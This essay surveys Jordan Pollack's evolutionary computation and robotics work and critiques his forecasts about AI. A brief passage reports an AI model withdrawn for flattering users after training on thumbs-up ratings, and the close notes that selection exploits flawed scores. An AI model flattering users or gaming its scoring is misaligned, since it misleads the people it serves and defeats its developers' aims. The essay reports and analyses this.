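*Coevolutionary Learning* (Juillé and Pollack, 1998) deals with the majority problem for cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once, each by the same rule and from the states of its near neighbours. In the majority problem there are 149 cells, each 0 or 1, and every cell should end up as 1 if most of them started as 1, and as 0 otherwise. This is hard because each cell's update depends on at most seven cells, itself included, rather than on the whole row.

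The rules evolved against a population of starting rows, which scored points when the rules failed on them. Without further constraints, the population soon fills with the hardest rows, those with almost equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Every rule is then reduced to guessing, and the scores no longer separate better rules from worse ones. Juillé and Pollack therefore gave a row no reward for a rule's failure if the rule did no better than chance on rows of that kind. This kept the rows slightly too hard for the current rules.

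| Rule | Correct, 149 cells |
|---|---|
| Best-known early hand-made rule (GKL) | 81.5% |
| Best rule from genetic programming | 82.4% |
| Juillé and Pollack, first rule | 85.1% |
| Juillé and Pollack, second rule | 86.0% |

These rules raised the record by three and a half points, after two decades of work by people and programs had raised it by about one.

### Lego structures

The lab's robot work began with static Lego structures. Karl Sims had evolved swimming and walking creatures from virtual blocks in 1994, but nobody could build them. Funes and Pollack wanted designs that would stand up when physically built, and in 1997 they evolved Lego bridges and crane arms.

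Their simulation concentrated on the joints, because Lego structures nearly always fail by bricks coming apart rather than breaking. They measured how much twisting force, or torque, a joint could resist, which depends on how many studs hold it together. The torque from a brick is its weight times its horizontal distance from the joint. Doubling an arm's length doubles both its weight and the average distance of its bricks from the base, so the torque at the base quadruples. The program counted a structure as stable if it found a way to distribute these loads among the joints, all the way to the ground, without exceeding any joint's limit.

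The fitness score was a simple measure, such as how far an arm reached. The program contained no engineering knowledge. Its designs looked untidy, but they held when people built them. A person still had to place every brick by hand.

### GOLEM

A 3D printer removed most of that work. *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000), published in *Nature* on 31 August, described GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics), software that evolved a robot's body and controller together.

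A robot could have bars, artificial neurons and actuators. The bars, joined at their ends by ball joints, formed the body. The neurons, which could be connected to each other in any pattern, formed the controller. Connecting a neuron to a bar turned the bar into an actuator, whose length changed with the neuron's output. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movement but not react to anything.

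Evolution started from 200 robots with no bars or neurons. At each step, the program picked a parent at random, favouring fitter robots, and altered a copy of it. It then tested the copy in simulation and replaced a randomly chosen robot with it. Each copy had a 10% chance of a small change to a bar's length or a connection's strength, a 3% chance of a split bar or joint, a 3% chance of gaining or losing a link between a neuron and a bar, and a 1% chance of gaining or losing a loose part. The program made at least one change to every copy. Fitness was the straight-line distance that the robot's centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its controller.

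Usually no robot moved for the first few dozen generations. To move, a robot needs neurons whose output varies and a link from them to a bar, and every robot scored zero until chance had produced both. A typical run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 tests. The successful robots had around 20 parts and crawled in quite different ways. Nothing in the program rewarded symmetry, but some robots were symmetrical, perhaps because a symmetrical robot is more likely to go straight. Runs on a parallel computer accidentally favoured simple robots, because their tests finished sooner and so they reproduced sooner.

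Lipson and Pollack chose three robots to build. Another program thickened the lines of each design into solid bars and joints, and the printer built the body in layers of melted plastic, with each ball already inside its socket. Printing took 12 to 22 hours. A person then snapped in the motors, and a microcontroller ran the evolved network. People had also written the simulation and designed the standard joint and motor mount, so "automatic" applies only to the arrangement of the parts.

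The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones. This table corrects for the difference in scale, with the distance actually measured in brackets:

| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance when built (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 (35) |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 (18) |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 (15) |

Lipson and Pollack wrote that the machines "faithfully reproduced" the behaviour of their virtual ancestors. This is a fair description of how they moved, but two of the three covered well under half the expected distance. Their limbs slipped because the simulated floor gave more grip than the real one. The robot that was slowest in simulation was the fastest when built. Three robots are too few to prove a pattern, but one would expect this result from selection on a flawed simulation, since designs that benefit from the flaw score higher and leave more offspring.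 ISAL, the artificial life society, calls this problem by its common name, the "reality gap".

The robots' lack of sensors was at least as serious a limitation. Maja Mataric, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, told HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) that designing and then making a body was "an amazing feat", but that it was unclear how anyone would do the same for sensors.

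### A robot that makes robots?

The *New York Times* reported the work on its front page under the headline "Scientists Report They Have Made Robot That Makes Its Own Robots". NPR's *Robots* (2000) described a robot "which constructs other robots", and people soon began to talk about robots that reproduced themselves.

The DEMO lab's evolved robots did not replicate themselves. An ordinary computer produced the designs and a commercial printer made the bodies, while the robots could only crawl. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) ruled out self-replication because the products were less capable than the system that made them and still needed human assembly. The printer, which cost about $50,000, could not print another printer. Some of the confusion started in the *Nature* paper, where Lipson and Pollack wrote that their software and printer together "form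 a primitive replicating robot". By the following spring, Pollack was saying in *Software Is a Cultural Solvent* (2001) that the method was "not 'self-replicating'".

He was more interested in what robots cost. Ten engineers on $100,000 a year who spend five years on a design cost $5 million. That adds only $5 to the cost of each robot if a company sells a million, but $500,000 if it sells ten. (Pollack put the price at $10 million each, which doesn't follow from his figures.) Many useful robots would be needed only a few times, or for a production run of six months. If software designed robots, their price could fall towards the price of their materials.

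Pollack's favourite example of a robot that made no commercial sense was a vacuum cleaner, which might cost $5 million to develop and $5,000 to buy, when a person could push a $100 one. The example turned out to be wrong, as iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 for about $200 and went on to sell millions. But the Roomba succeeded through mass production, and Pollack's argument was about machines that nobody would make in large numbers. Automatic design hasn't yet created the industry he hoped for in those machines.

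### Later work

GOLEM changed one part at a time, which is a slow way to evolve a robot with six similar legs. Gregory Hornby and Pollack next evolved sets of rules for growing a design. A rule that builds a leg can be used six times, so a single mutation to it can improve or ruin all six legs. They used this method to evolve tables and walking robots with many more parts than the GOLEM robots had.

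The lab also returned to Ficici's prediction game. In *Evolving Complexity in Cooperative and Competitive Noisy Prediction Games*, Moran and Pollack (2019) studied populations that cooperate with some partners and compete with others, and found signs of the continuing growth in complexity that the lab had sought since the 1990s. But later work at Brandeis found that much of the added structure did nothing for the programs that carried it, and that whether complexity grew at all depended on the game, the kind of program and the method of selection. A new algorithm, QueMEU, did better at keeping useful complexity growing.

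Co-evolution also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate has to play many others. Jack Garbus, Thomas Willkens, Alexander Lalejini and Pollack addressed this in "Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning" (2024). Their program keeps a family tree of the candidates and estimates the results of many matches from how the players' relatives did against each other. This saved a lot of computation early in a run. In their open-ended test, complexity grew faster at first with the estimates, but the ordinary method caught up given enough time.

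In "Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution" (2025), Garbus and Pollack applied an idea similar to Hornby's to neural networks. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights. If those weights are the product of two thin matrices, 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000, evolution has only 20,000 numbers to adjust, and changing one of them alters a whole row or column of weights. They tested this on video-based control tasks and on small transformers that predict text. The method matched or beat evolving the weights directly, and did especially well on text.

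## Pollack's argument that intelligence must be evolved

Pollack wanted evolution to take over from programmers because he thought they had reached the limit of what they could build. He made the argument in two pieces for Edge in 2001 and again in a short essay there, *AI Will Arise* (2007). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Teams of people lose control of a program beyond a certain size. In 2001 he put the limit at about ten million lines of code, and in 2007 at between ten and one hundred million.
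2. A brain, a creature or an ecosystem is as complex as a program of about ten billion lines.
3. Faster computers don't close the gap, because nobody knows what to run on them.
4. So researchers should stop trying to write a mind and should reproduce the process that designs minds in nature.

Pollack argued that Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, would not solve AI. Anyone could connect a Cray supercomputer to the smallest robot, he reasoned, and the robot would come alive if computer time were all it lacked.

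Pollack had no doubt that computation could produce a mind. He rejected "magical soul-power" and distanced himself from the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the mind does something no computer can. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had worried that artificial life lacked some essence that real organisms have. Pollack replied that it lacked only the right organization and enough complexity, and that the field would know whether it had succeeded when it reached ten billion lines.

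### Where the numbers come from

The ten-million-line limit was already too low when Pollack gave it. Windows 2000 had roughly 30 million lines by most counts, and the Linux kernel has since passed 40 million. Pollack dismissed Windows as "DOS with wallpaper", meaning that the extra code made it bigger but not more complex. He may have been right, but if code can grow without becoming more complex, the number of lines is a poor way to compare a program with a brain.

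The figure of ten billion does not come from a measurement. In the 2007 essay, Pollack assumed a similar figure, "tens of billions", and defended it by analogy with the number of cells in a body. The analogy is loose, because an adult human has about 30 trillion cells.

A common objection is based on the size of the human genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits to store and the whole genome takes about 775 million bytes. At 40 characters a line, that is as long as a program of some 19 million lines, well within Pollack's 2007 limit. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a lower figure, a million lines, by allowing for repetition in the DNA and assigning half of the rest to the brain. The biologist P. Z. Myers replied that a genome is not a blueprint, because it works only inside a living cell and a developing body. A newborn's brain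 also needs years of experience before it can do much.

This objection weakens Pollack's number more than his conclusion. Even if a program of 19 million lines could grow into a mind, and a large company could type that many lines, nobody would know what to type. Nature found its version by trial and error over a very long time.

### Intelligence outside the mind

Fifty years after the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, Pollack (2006) argued in *Mindless Intelligence* that AI had stalled because researchers were preoccupied with simulating the human mind. He proposed to revive it by studying intelligence in natural systems outside the mind, which he called "ectomental". His keywords for the article include evolution, self-organization, embryogenesis (the growth of an embryo) and autopoiesis (a living thing's continual production of its own parts).

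These systems all produce intricate designs without a designer. An embryo grows from one cell into a body without any cell directing the process. Flight also evolved without being planned. In Pollack's 2001 account, wings developed from appendages that had helped some animals jump further and others balance. Biologists call this reuse of an existing part for a new function exaptation.

Pollack's argument depends only on the claim that a process without a mind can design things no engineer could, which is hard to dispute. Calling evolution intelligent is a stronger claim, and a doubtful one, because evolution can't consider a problem before trying something.

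His diagnosis of AI is more doubtful. In the year the article came out, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers. This helped start deep learning, the revival of neural networks, and the field recovered through learning. Pollack's complaint does apply to much of symbolic AI, whose researchers tried to copy human reasoning. Today's language models imitate what people write, and their developers mostly don't try to copy the steps in human thinking. But human writing is still very different from the embryos and ecosystems he recommended as models for AI.

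### Selling used cars

In 2007, Edge asked its contributors what they were optimistic about, and Pollack answered with *AI Will Arise*. He wrote that he often attacked the idea of programming intelligence directly, but still expected machines to become intelligent enough "to treat as living creatures". He thought that three streams of work would come together.

Web bots, the animated figures that helped or sold to visitors on web pages, would improve because they made money. Their owners would program them to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and the profits from a bot that could sell life insurance would fund a better one. The toy industry would make animatronics, the lifelike mechanical puppets built for films and theme parks, cheaper until a humanoid body was affordable. The best sales software in such a body could then replace the staff of a car showroom. But these "saledroids"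 would be empty puppets unless people operated them remotely. Sentience would come from the remaining stream, once researchers had replicated the open-ended process by which evolution produced it, and the sentient machine would then take over the puppet and sell used cars for a living.

Pollack gave no dates, and events have happened in a different order from the one he forecast. Web bots became capable first, and chatbots could hold long conversations and write working programs before anyone had a cheap general-purpose body for them or an open-ended evolutionary process. His forecast doesn't help settle whether any of them is sentient, because he treated sentience and high intelligence as arriving together.

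Pollack was shrewd about the psychological weaknesses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively, and said that extra training with users' thumbs-up ratings was partly to blame. Nobody had programmed the flattery, and the feedback loop was much like the one Pollack described.

### Learning instead of evolution

Pollack was right that nobody would write an intelligent program by hand. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of a few hundred lines that could run models from Meta's Llama 2 family, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. The weights came from training, and no one could have written them by hand. A weight is not a line of code, so this doesn't confirm Pollack's figure of ten billion lines, but it fits his view that a capable system would have to be far bigger than anything people could write.

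Even if people can't program intelligence, it doesn't have to evolve, because a system can also learn. Pollack knew this well, having spent his early career training networks by backpropagation, which is also how developers train language models. Backpropagation calculates how to improve every weight at once, while an evolutionary algorithm only tests whether a random change helped, which gives far less information per attempt.

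Developers of language models also had the Internet's text to learn from. In 2001 Pollack was telling his parents and in-laws to get on the Internet because all of human culture, down to every book and hobby, was now part of it. According to the short technical introduction in *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024), companies trained language models on trillions of words, including almost all the public text on the Internet. Pollack had concluded that researchers would have to reproduce the process that designs minds. The companies got a long way by training on text that people had written, though one could argue in Pollack's defence that evolution still did the hard part by producing the brains that wrote it.

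Of Pollack's claims, the one about computer time has held up worst. Developers have made language models better largely by using more computation, along with more text and better methods. Pollack could fairly answer that computation was useless until somebody knew how to use it. He described his lab's question as how a program could "write itself simply by wasting computer time", which also describes the training of a neural network fairly well. But he thought the missing idea was a theory of self-organization, and an improved version of a method from the 1980s turned out to be enough.

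Simulated evolution might well need even more computer time. Natural evolution took place across a whole planet for about four billion years, and nobody knows how much of that a simulation could skip.

Pollack seems to have published no general statement on large language models or AI risk since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so his published views on the future of AI predate today's systems. The nearest thing to an update is a technical paper, *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025). In it, Garbus and Pollack evolved all the weights of a small transformer, which they believed nobody had published before. They evolved the network on 1,024 short children's stories, using a population of 512 over 300 generations. The stories came from OpenAI models trained by backpropagation, so the evolved network still depended on that method indirectly.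 Garbus and Pollack acknowledged that their results were "not yet competitive" with those of the small models that other researchers had trained by backpropagation on such stories.

They closed with a line from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". This is a long way from saying that computer time is not what AI needs. Their case for evolution is now partly that it can use computers that backpropagation can't. Large training runs need chips close together, with very fast cables between them, because the machines constantly exchange large amounts of data. In the evolutionary method, a child's weights are

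$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{parent}} + \sigma\,\epsilon(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the mutation and $\epsilon(\tau)$ is the noise that a random number generator produces from the seed $\tau$. If every computer already has the parent, it needs only the parent's label and one seed to reconstruct the child, however large the network is. Cheap computers anywhere in the world could therefore take part. It's a sensible argument, but so far it is about what evolution might do at scale.

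Evolution has done better in combination with language models. In 2001 Pollack observed that random mixtures of organic chemicals are full of possible behaviours, while random strings of machine code are "99.9% useless". Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), which evolves a population of programs, avoids this problem by using a language model to propose the mutations. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The evolutionary part is close to what Pollack had in mind, but the language model learned from human code.

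### The missing open-ended process

Pollack's approach depended on an evolutionary process that keeps producing innovations, and he openly said he did not have one. At the end of 2001 he reported limited successes in games, problem solving and robotics, but "no open ended self-organizing reaction. Yet." On his homepage, he described open-ended innovation as still "a ways off". In 2017 he told BrandeisNOW that progress in artificial life was "slow and hard won" and that it took a supercomputer to simulate even one neuron.

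The lab made its strongest claim five years later, in *Evolving Unbounded Neural Complexity in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Willkens and Pollack, 2022), which used what they called the collision game. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (Garbus, Willkens and colleagues, 2024) describes the game. Two players, each controlled by a neural network, move left or right along a line. One is a "host", which should collide with friendly partners (mutualists) and avoid hostile ones (parasites). A host that only ever meets one kind needs no intelligence, because it can always collide or always retreat. If it might meet either, it has to tell them apart, so parasites gain by passing for mutualists, and mutualists have to find signals that parasites can't fake.

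No outside standard defines good play in this game, so Willkens and Pollack examined the networks themselves. They measured a network's complexity by counting the connections that contribute to its output, and found that complexity kept growing.

"Unbounded" is a strong word for this, since a finite experiment can show only that growth hadn't levelled off by the end. The players also had the same task throughout, moving along a line and working out whom they had met, whereas natural evolution produced new tasks as well as more complicated ways of doing old ones.

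Other researchers also consider the problem unsolved. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) still lists open-ended environments among the main goals of artificial life. It cites Ficici and Pollack's 1998 work for a key difficulty, the mediocre stable state.

### Humanoid robots and other forecasts

In April 2001 Pollack said there would be no general-purpose humanoid robot "for centuries". He expected hundreds of kinds of "dumb, special-purpose machines" instead, for jobs like clearing gutters and shovelling snow. His reasons were mostly economic. He considered ink-jet printers and cash machines the real robots of the day because they earned back what they cost. A humanoid would have to be cheap enough to hire in place of a person.

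Companies began to cross that gap within 25 years. Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot with arms, has moved containers in a Georgia warehouse for a paying customer since 2024. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. When Neo can't do a chore, a 1X employee can operate it remotely, making it close to the puppet "inhabited by low wage workers over broadband" that Pollack described in a 2007 essay.

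Neither machine can do the range of work a person can, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed. But "centuries" now looks far too long. His mistake about robots partly follows from his mistake about AI, because the learning methods behind language models are also a large part of why robots have improved.

His predictions about consumer electronics were more accurate. In the same interview, six years before Apple released the iPhone, he predicted that the BlackBerry and its rivals would develop into a single device for voice, video, music and e-mail that people would use all day. He also predicted, roughly correctly, that film photography would be finished once a good digital camera cost $250. He expected eyepieces to show people their computer desktops "in a few years", but they took much longer and have yet to replace the screen.

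### Danger

The Edge interviewer also asked Pollack about Martin Rees, the British astrophysicist, who argued that 21st-century technology would threaten humanity far more than any natural hazard. Rees worried, among other things, that microscopic machines might copy themselves out of control. In his answer, Pollack mentioned Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had appeared in *Wired* in 2000. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that reproduce themselves, and that small groups could misuse the knowledge without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons require. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

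Pollack agreed that there were risks, especially from artificial chemistry, genetically engineered species and tiny weapons. But he thought that pollution, disease and war were greater risks, and that poverty and desperation could trigger catastrophes. He also ranked the end of private ownership, which he was campaigning against at the time, as a greater threat than his cheaper robots.

Runaway replication was impractical for machines the size of Pollack's robots. A bacterium can copy itself from the chemicals around it, but a robot needs motors and chips, and no robot was going to "eat an old fax machine to make babies" or take control of the factories and raw materials. This is still true because a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and relies on suppliers all over the world.

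Pollack saw a "very slight risk" that networks of servers and routers would become self-aware. He said nobody understood how billions of neurons become a coherent personality, so nobody could tell whether a million servers might organize themselves the same way. He had once proposed that the Pentagon watch the communications and power networks for signs of artificial life, much as SETI projects listen for signals from other planets. In the near term, he was more worried about viruses that spread through Microsoft's e-mail software, as the ILOVEYOU worm had the previous May.

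His reasoning doesn't support his estimate, because if nobody understands how a mind emerges from neurons, nobody can know that the risk is slight. He was also thinking of an accident, in which a mind appears in machines that people built for other purposes. Most of the present debate is about whether systems that companies build to be intelligent will pursue the aims their developers intended.

Pollack's method would make that problem harder. The designer of an evolved mind would choose how to score it and leave the rest to selection. The DEMO lab had seen with both its robots and its game players how badly a score can fail to measure what the designer wants.
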